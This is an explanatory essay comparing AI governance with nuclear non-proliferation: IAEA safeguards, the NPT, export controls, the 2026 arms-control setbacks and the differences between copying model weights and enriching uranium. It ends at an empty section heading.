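# AI and Nuclear Weapons: Whether the Analogy Holds, and What Happens to Controls When Actors Do Not Follow Democratic Procedures

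## What is being compared, and by whom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human intelligence. By 2026 the most capable systems write programs, help with research and find weaknesses in computer networks. Nuclear weapons are bombs that release energy from atomic nuclei. Company heads, officials and scholars often compare the two, and many propose that governments control AI the way they control nuclear technology: with export controls, inspections, treaties and deterrence. Whether those methods would work depends on how far the comparison holds. It also depends on whether governments, companies and individuals follow the rules, because most of these controls rely on laws, legislatures, courts or agreements that they can choose to ignore.

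### The two technologies

Every nuclear weapon relies on fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. When a neutron strikes the right kind of nucleus, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough material is close enough together, the number of splits multiplies at each step, and the reaction finishes in about a millionth of a second. Weapon-builders have used two materials for this, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one of these fissile materials, and both require extensive industry to produce. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which splits readily. Enrichment plants, typically halls full of centrifuges, raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power stations and to about 90 percent for bombs. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so operators make it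 in reactors and then separate it chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel.

The AI systems being compared are models, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. Developers set the weights by training. A training program feeds the model text, images or computer code, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many times. Training runs on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), and a leading developer uses tens of thousands of them for weeks or months to train one model. Specialists call this processing power compute. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can run a copy of the model on suitable machines, using far less hardware than training required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep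 the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish theirs. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model.

Both technologies are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, and a model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the person fixing them.

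### Who makes the comparison, and what for

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, uses the comparison to argue for international inspection of AI. In May 2023 he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The proposed agency would cover any project above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and impose restrictions on deployment and security levels. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries would follow. Models below the threshold would stay free of licences and audits. The proposed agency would have more power than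 the real IAEA, which accounts for nuclear material and reports what it finds but cannot order a state to run fewer reactors.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again called for a body like the IAEA and warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin", according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that he described three possible endings of the AI race to his staff in October 2026. In the first, which he reportedly favours, an IAEA-style body audits the most powerful systems before launch and controls how much computing capacity the world uses. In the second, the leading laboratories merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the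 third, which Altman called terrible, a single developer reaches self-improving AI first and cuts its rivals off from chips.

Others have also pointed to the IAEA. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bomb and was later haunted by it. Hassabis did not explicitly accept the comparison but held up the IAEA as a guide, according to Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) noted that António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, also proposed an AI equivalent of the agency.

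Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, uses the same history to argue for a different policy of keeping the ingredients away from adversaries. In January 2026, when the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he told an interviewer that the plan was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He makes a broader claim in an essay on his website, where he describes AI as one of the rare technologies that remake the whole policy landscape, as nuclear weapons remade geopolitics.

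American officials who want to build AI faster have compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, the wartime US government programme that produced the first atomic bombs. An advisory body to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed in 2024 that the government race to build advanced AI through a programme modelled on that project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The security-policy magazine War on the Rocks quotes both.

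On 30 June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the newest AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The government was restricting access to new models at the time. Eighteen days earlier it had placed an export control on Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to them. *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, a news agency report in The Straits Times, describes the speech as a tacit defence of that policy, which critics called licensing in all but name.

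Some comparisons serve mainly to raise alarm. Elon Musk has described AI as far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article. In 2023 hundreds of leading people in the field signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects that a nuclear attack does its harm all at once, and that equating AI with it invites the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the arms race.

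The IAEA and the Manhattan Project come from the same history but stand for nearly opposite policies. The agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology worldwide and guards against its diversion to weapons, while the project was a secret effort to build a weapon first. Saying that AI resembles nuclear weapons therefore settles very little about what anyone ought to do. Several of those drawing the comparison also have money at stake. A ban on selling chips to China hampers Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and costly inspections may burden a small laboratory more than a large one. Infobae reports a similar complaint from Meta and Nvidia, who argue that a self-regulatory body planned by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would shield the three from smaller companies. None of this shows that the comparison is wrong, but it is a reason to judge each proposal by its argument and to put little weight on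 the prominence of whoever makes it.

### What scholars do with the analogy

Sophia Hatz (2025), a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, asked in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* how researchers, as distinct from executives and officials, use the comparison. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles and reports that paired terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence". She kept works that mainly aimed to provide insight into AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions, then checked their reference lists for more. She excluded works that engaged too little with any nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to AI in weapons. She sorted the remaining 43 works into four problem areas.

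The first is the early development of a transformative technology, particularly between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945. Several works examine whether secrecy helped. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research quiet, with limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord, one of the scholars in the review, points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security, and he concludes that nobody should postpone work on AI safety in the hope that secrecy will provide time for it at the end. The comparison also covers the period from 1944 to 1951, when statesmen seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international organisation. The best-known proposal, the American Baruch Plan, failed. According to one reading in the review, the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make US dominance permanent.

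Most scholars in the second area, international security and strategy, decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They still borrow from arms race theory. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the security dilemma, in which each side's effort to protect itself alarms the other, with features of a patent race. In their model, competition is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and spending more on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

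The third area covers international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, are frequent models. Most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" also stress how poorly the analogy can fit. Many writers in this group look for something in AI that inspectors could count and settle on chips as the counterpart of fissile material, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Hatz, citing a paper by Sastry and colleagues, reports two limits to this comparison. Chips emit no radiation by which to detect them, and releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

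The fourth area, domestic safety regulation, draws its lessons from nuclear power stations and has little to do with bombs. One proposal would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below fixed thresholds, as nuclear operators must. Others adapt the nuclear industry's reporting of accidents and near-misses, or the rules that make a plant's operator liable for harm and require insurance. Hatz calls this group of works quite optimistic.

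Her main conclusion answers critics who reject the analogy because the two technologies differ. She argues that scholars use it for at least three purposes that do not require close similarity. First, they borrow concepts, such as deterrence and stability, which help them state exactly where AI competition differs from nuclear competition. Second, they draw warnings from it, including from the differences, since it is useful to learn that a policy that succeeded for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. Third, they use it to make bold options easier to discuss. A proposal for international control of compute seems less outlandish when Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control.

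That is a persuasive account of how the literature works, but a weaker defence of the analogy itself, because the selection rules favoured works that recommended nuclear lessons and excluded those that discussed the analogy without drawing recommendations from it. The review also records how the analogy is used without measuring the results, so it doesn't show whether the concepts the analogy clarifies are misleading or whether the bold options it makes thinkable would work.

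### When a nuclear lesson transfers

People can borrow concepts and bold options from one field for the other with little justification, because doing so doesn't commit them to a prediction. But the claim that a measure will work on AI because it worked on nuclear technology, or will fail because it failed there, is justified only if AI shares the property that made the measure succeed or fail.

One lesson drawn from nuclear weapons is that governments can slow a weapon's spread by controlling what goes into it. To the extent that this has worked, it is because fissile material is an excludable input, meaning that the weapons require it and its holders can keep it from others. Whether the lesson applies to AI depends on whether chips and trained model weights are also excludable inputs. The answer may differ between the two, in which case the lesson would hold for one stage of AI development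 but not for another.

If the Baruch Plan failed because a rival judged that it would freeze the leader's advantage, then it failed because of how rival states behave, not because of anything specific to uranium. States have not changed in that respect, so a rival could reject controls on AI for the same reason, however different the two technologies are.

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons counts against a lesson drawn from nuclear weapons only if the lesson depends on the property that differs. A long list of differences is therefore weaker evidence against the analogy than it seems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists judged the differences more significant than the similarities, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear framing inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. They may well be right about many proposals.

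The test assumes that we know why a nuclear measure succeeded or failed, but often we do not. Hatz notes that several of the scholars she reviewed admit they have a single case and no way to see what would have happened otherwise. Historians who disagree about whether inspections, alliances or expense kept a country from building a bomb therefore also disagree about which property AI would need to share.

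### Democratic procedures, and three ways of not following them

Whether a control suits the technology is a separate question from who decides to apply or ignore it. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. Much of that domestic work depends on democratic procedures, the rules under which accountable officials, acting within the law, make the decisions that bind the public, and under which legislatures, courts, elections and the press can check those decisions. This definition concerns how a decision is made, regardless of whether the decision is wise or popular.

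A government may have no democratic procedures to evade when it decides to build a bomb. In North Korea, no election can remove the leader, no independent court can stop him, and no free newspaper can report what he has ordered.

A democratic government may bypass its own procedures. After Anthropic resisted certain military uses of its models, the US Department of Defense designated the company a "supply chain risk", and War on the Rocks reports that courts found the department's action unlawful. Whether an order is a bypass depends on whether the law gave the official the power in question and whether a court or legislature can review how the official used it. Being severe or poorly explained does not alone make an order a bypass. The export control on Anthropic's models raises the same issue, which the critics' phrase about licensing does not settle.

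Finally, a private actor may decide for the public without any authority to do so. War on the Rocks compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Each is one person whose decision could harm millions. But voters choose the president, who can be impeached or removed for incapacity, and officers can refuse to carry out an illegal order, though these checks may not be reliable in practice. Company heads answer to investors and shareholders. The contrast slightly overstates the checks on the president, since members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons first.

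Companies lawfully make decisions that affect the public every day, and for most products, a legislature that dislikes the results can pass a law. The worry about AI applies where one firm's decision puts a very large risk on people who have no say in it, before any law covers the matter. Altman and his co-authors acknowledged this problem in OpenAI's 2023 statement, writing that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it.

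All three of these differ from non-compliance, or breaking an agreement, because "undemocratic" describes how an actor reaches a decision, not whether it keeps its obligations. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, but it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under a 1987 treaty while American inspectors watched. The United States, a democracy, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without breaking any international obligation, because it gave the six months' notice the treaty required. Members of Congress challenged the withdrawal in court, arguing that the president could not act alone, but the court dismissed the case without ruling on that point.

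The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. Inspectors can discover that a state has hidden a centrifuge hall or a data centre, whatever its form of government, but they cannot return a decision to parliament when a president has made it alone. A domestic court sometimes can, though it cannot make a foreign government admit inspectors.

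## How did nuclear controls work, and what did they achieve?

Governments control the spread of nuclear weapons through a treaty in which most of them renounce the bomb, inspectors who track nuclear material, and agreements among exporters about what they will sell. This system took decades to assemble. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, a historian of the agency recalls that several leading figures of the time believed nobody could prevent the bomb from spreading globally. She adds that those who write the rules for a technology are also claiming leadership in it.

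### The bargain in the treaty

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and under Article VI the five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

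*A Broken Bargain?* (2026), by the British nuclear policy think tank BASIC, describes these promises as interlocking, since the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb on the understanding that the others would pursue disarmament. The disarmament promise, in Article VI, is less precise. It sets no deadline or numerical targets and assigns no inspector to check progress, whereas states that renounce the bomb must open their nuclear material accounts to inspectors.

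Non-nuclear states also have a reason to sign that doesn't depend on the five nuclear-weapon states. Many governments would rather have no bomb in their region than have one themselves, but would feel forced to build one if a neighbour did. A treaty that binds both states, with inspectors to check compliance, lets both go without the bomb. This is probably the best argument that the treaty changes what states do.

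### How inspectors keep count

A new member signs a safeguards agreement and sends the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material. It also hands over the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out where someone might remove material. The plant's operator then weighs and samples whatever enters, leaves or stays, and the national authority passes the figures to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Typically once a year, the operator takes a full inventory and calculates a balance:

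material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result would be zero if measurements were perfect and the operator kept honest records, but in practice it never is, because scales and samples have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. They also check the operator's figures by counting items, taking radiation readings and sending samples to the agency's laboratory. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container between visits.

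The agency compares any gap with what it calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of material at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which the agency defines as uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and critics have long argued that a skilled designer could manage with less. The agency also sets time limits for detection, based on how long it would take to turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year.

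In June 2025, for example, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That stockpile contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and eleven months later Iran had still not let inspectors into them, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Careful accounting established how much material there had been, but it can't show where the material is once a government keeps inspectors out.

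Accounting is also less exact at very large plants. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1 percent, the standard error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times that error, or roughly 260 kilograms. At such plants, inspectors calculate the material balance more often and rely more on cameras and seals. Most power stations are much easier to check because their fuel comes in large sealed assemblies that inspectors can count.

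If the figures are inconsistent or a state refuses access, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find the state in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. Unlike the agency, the Council can impose sanctions, but any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto them.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

For its first two decades under the treaty, the IAEA mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, an NPT member, had been secretly running a large, undeclared programme to enrich uranium. Iraq's declared material had been in order, but some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors had visited routinely.

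The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state declares its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its stock of nuclear material. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can then find single particles of uranium on the cloths and measure how enriched they are, so it is hard to clean a building well enough to hide what happened there.

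About 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but joining is voluntary, so the strongest inspections apply only in states that have agreed to them. Brazil has never signed it. Iran applied it provisionally but stopped in February 2021.

### The suppliers' lists

The NPT also forbids its members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will apply. In the early 1970s a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, drew up a list of the goods this rule covers. It is called a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

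In 1974 India, which had not signed the NPT, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on stricter export guidelines. In 1992, after learning how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought abroad, they added a second list covering dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools and high-strength metals. They also agreed to sell major nuclear items only to states with safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

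The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own licensing law. Members can also set them aside for political reasons. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from the rule on full safeguards, although India had nuclear weapons and remained outside the NPT. Such controls delay a programme and make it more expensive, but they did not stop the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan from selling centrifuge technology to several governments through a private network.

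### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them within about a decade. Nine have them today: the five recognised powers plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

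Neither figure makes a good baseline. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the treaty had failed. Still, political scientists who list nuclear programmes count about thirty states that at least explored building weapons. Ten of them, including South Africa, built their own, and the others either were stopped or lost interest.

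No state has tested a nuclear weapon while it was undisputedly a non-nuclear member of the treaty. The five recognised powers had the bomb before the treaty existed. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal before its first test. The treaty's defenders can cite this record as evidence that the treaty worked, but we would also expect the same record if the treaty changed nothing and states that wanted the bomb stayed out or left. The individual cases help to distinguish between these explanations.

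### Why states gave up

A September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* argues that the nuclear analogy makes nuclear controls look more successful than they were. According to the article, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, pressure from the superpowers often restrained states more than international institutions did, and sometimes the expense was enough to restrain them.

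South Korea and Taiwan are the best evidence for the role of pressure. Both depended on the United States for their defence. It offered them protection and access to its market, and threatened to cut off military support if they continued their weapons programmes. Both also joined the NPT, which makes it harder to separate the effect of pressure from that of the treaty. South Korea ratified in 1975, while its programme was still under way, partly because the United States and Canada wanted it to join before they helped with power reactors. Taiwan had ratified in 1970 and pursued the bomb in secret anyway. It gave up for good in 1988, after a senior scientist defected with evidence and the United States insisted that it close the reactor involved. Because Taiwan had ratified the treaty, the evidence also showed that it had broken a commitment.

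The article attributes the decisions of Sweden and Switzerland not to build nuclear weapons to cost. Cost can't be the only reason, because Pakistan and North Korea were far poorer and still paid for them. Cost deters governments that have other ways to be safe or better uses for the money. Sweden, for example, had to choose between a bomb and modern conventional forces, and had reason to think NATO would intervene if the Soviet Union attacked.

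Argentina and Brazil changed their nuclear policies when civilian governments replaced military ones and turned towards regional cooperation. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so their membership can hardly have caused the change. Democracy alone doesn't explain it, since India and Israel were democracies when they built their weapons. The Argentine and Brazilian generals had also begun to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980, before civilian rule. The end of the two countries' rivalry probably mattered at least as much as the change of regime.

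South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and joined the NPT in 1991. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, where South African forces had fought them, and the Soviet threat was fading, so the government had less use for a deterrent. Some historians suspect that it also did not want to leave the bomb to a government led by the African National Congress. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the weapons only in 1993, after they were gone. The treaty's main contribution came after the weapons were dismantled, when IAEA inspectors went through the production records and checked that all the nuclear material was accounted for.

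Repeating the result with AI would require different conditions under each of the four explanations. Accounting requires something that can be counted. Pressure from a patron requires a state with enough leverage over the countries it wants to restrain, which the United States never had over the Soviet Union or China. Cost restrains only governments that can do without the technology, and there may be fewer of those for AI because it has uses across the whole economy. The fourth explanation depends on a rivalry ending, and outsiders cannot rely on that happening in time.

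### What the statistics add

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) compares members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members, year by year, and finds that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A simple comparison would overstate the treaty's effect, because a country with no wish for the bomb gives up nothing by signing. The study tried to correct for this by estimating each state's general willingness to accept treaty commitments from its record of joining other treaties, and the difference remained after this adjustment.

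That answers part of the objection. A government that readily joins agreements on trade or the environment may be more inclined to join the NPT, but that doesn't tell us much about whether it has an enemy that makes a bomb attractive. If a lack of enemies leads a state both to sign the treaty and to forgo the bomb, the method will overstate the treaty's effect. The number of cases is also small, because few states have ever pursued the bomb, and by the late 1990s hardly any remained outside the treaty to compare with its members. The study makes it hard to maintain that the NPT had no effect, but it can't show that the treaty was the main reason states didn't build the bomb.

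Case histories may understate the effect of pressure for a similar reason. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Nicholas Miller, 2014) argues that American laws of the late 1970s, which threatened to cut off aid to states acquiring sensitive nuclear technology, worked mostly by deterring governments from starting a programme. The sanctions that the United States imposed look ineffective because they fell on states that had expected them and gone ahead anyway. If Miller is right, lists of known programmes leave out many of the cases in which the threat worked.

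### Does the analogy flatter the record?

The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that institutions get too much credit, and that the regime was almost powerless against states that were determined to have the bomb and could withstand pressure, such as India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Even China and France, two of the recognised nuclear powers, were slow to cooperate and did not join the NPT until 1992.

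Its second argument is that the absence of nuclear war in the 81 years since Nagasaki owes a good deal to luck, though many people credit hotlines, arms control talks and careful deterrence. The article cites the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American planners prepared to invade Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union already had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. On this account, AI controls modeled on the nuclear system would copy one that succeeded partly through luck.

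The argument about luck is hard to dismiss, but the article's example, the near misses of 1962, comes from before many of the controls existed. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963 because of the Cuban missile crisis. The near misses therefore show what the two sides risked without such controls, but can't show how much the controls helped later.

The article separates institutions from power too sharply in its account of proliferation. American officials pressing Seoul and Taipei could invoke a treaty obligation, and inspections and export licences gave governments information they could act on. The institutions did little against a determined state when no powerful government backed them, but with that backing they made pressure easier to apply and promises easier to check. A proposal for an "IAEA for AI" that copies the agency but not the great powers' willingness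 to enforce its findings omits the more effective part of nuclear controls.

### The regime in 2026

Unlike the NPT, the treaties between Washington and Moscow were meant to limit arsenals that already existed. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2025 it had 12,241, 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) count cited by Geo News. The end of the Cold War made most of that reduction possible, and the treaties let each side confirm that the other was reducing too.

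New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, as Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) explains. Russia had halted on-site inspections and data exchanges in 2023, although both governments said they were keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. China is expanding its arsenal from about 600 warheads towards a projected 1,000 by 2030, and it refuses to accept limits until the two larger powers make deep cuts.

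Russia proposed keeping New START's limits for another year. When the treaty expired, the two sides reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months while they talked, as Lewis and Stein discussed on their arms control podcast in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). After the six months, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the leading Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under present conditions. All three of the largest nuclear powers are now seeking to upgrade their arsenals, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). In November, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, said that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to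 reduce nuclear risks, but that agreement does not limit the number of warheads.

The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties by the UN's count. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and the meeting that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed document. The immediate cause was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text forward for adoption. Russia, China and Iran also blocked an attempt to save the part about improving future reviews, according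 to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Observers disagree about how significant this is. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that these meetings should not focus on such issues. He thinks the treaty is working better than its conferences. Wan (2026), who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, replies in effect in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the quarrel over Iran hid the draft's failings.

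The drafting history supports Wan. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight, and Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), by the last version negotiators had dropped the passages on a successor to New START, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and halting the production of fissile material. They had also dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, one of the few places where the draft touched on AI. If the conference had adopted the document, it would have recorded little agreement.

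Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that every legal obligation under the treaty still stands, but warned the nuclear powers not to expect other states to keep their commitments if they neglect their own. Safeguards don't depend on a review conference, so inspectors can keep working wherever governments admit them. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next review is due in 2031.

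The dispute over Iran is more immediate. By October 2026 the IAEA had reported Iran to the Security Council, according to a headline alongside Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). Any penalty from the Council needs the consent of Russia, China and the United States. Russia and China had sided with Iran in New York over the procedural text, and the United States had bombed the sites that the inspectors want to see.

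## Does AI spread the way nuclear weapons do?

Nuclear weapons have reached only nine countries in 81 years. AI models spread faster. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that by 2024 anyone could download many models that were only one generation behind the best. But a government that downloads a model may be unable to build the next one, whereas Pakistan had to learn to make the material for its bombs. AI models are much easier to pass on than to build.

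### Making one and copying one

The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Enrichment plants measure the effort of concentrating it in separative work units (SWU). For a given amount of product, waste and feed,

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren applies this to natural uranium, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93 percent takes 202 SWU and 232 kilograms of feed.

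At that enrichment, a significant quantity is about 27 kilograms of uranium, which takes roughly 5,400 SWU and six tonnes of natural uranium to produce. Iran's oldest centrifuges each produce 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, so the work would take 5,400 to 6,800 machine-years. A modern commercial centrifuge produces about 50 SWU a year, which would cut that to about 110 machine-years. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) assumes a weapon needs only 20 kilograms at 90 percent and arrives at about 4,000 SWU, but on either estimate the second bomb takes as much enrichment as the first.

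A model with one trillion parameters has one trillion adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits a second can copy the file in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, and the sender still has the original.

By contrast, training a large model can take thousands of machine-years, as enriching a bomb's worth of uranium did on early centrifuges. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, and at least twenty tokens per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A high-end chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 9,500 years, so a developer with 40,000 such chips would need about three months. This is a rough estimate, and models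 that use only a small part of their parameters for each token can need far less computation.

But nobody has to repeat the training to get a second copy of the model. The recipient still needs chips to run it. The weights alone would nearly fill the memory of eight Nvidia H200s, which fit in one server, and serving millions of users takes thousands of chips. A small group could therefore run a copied model for its own purposes, but few organisations could offer it to a whole country or train its successor.

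Every control on finished weapons relies on the weapons being hard to copy. Klyman and Piliero point out that outsiders can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border. A model file can be sent across a border without anyone there seeing it. Copying also undermines disarmament, because the kind of accounting that confirmed South Africa had disarmed could not show that a company had deleted its last copy of a model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has taken them, controls have to act on something other than the file.

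### Can suppliers withhold the ingredients?

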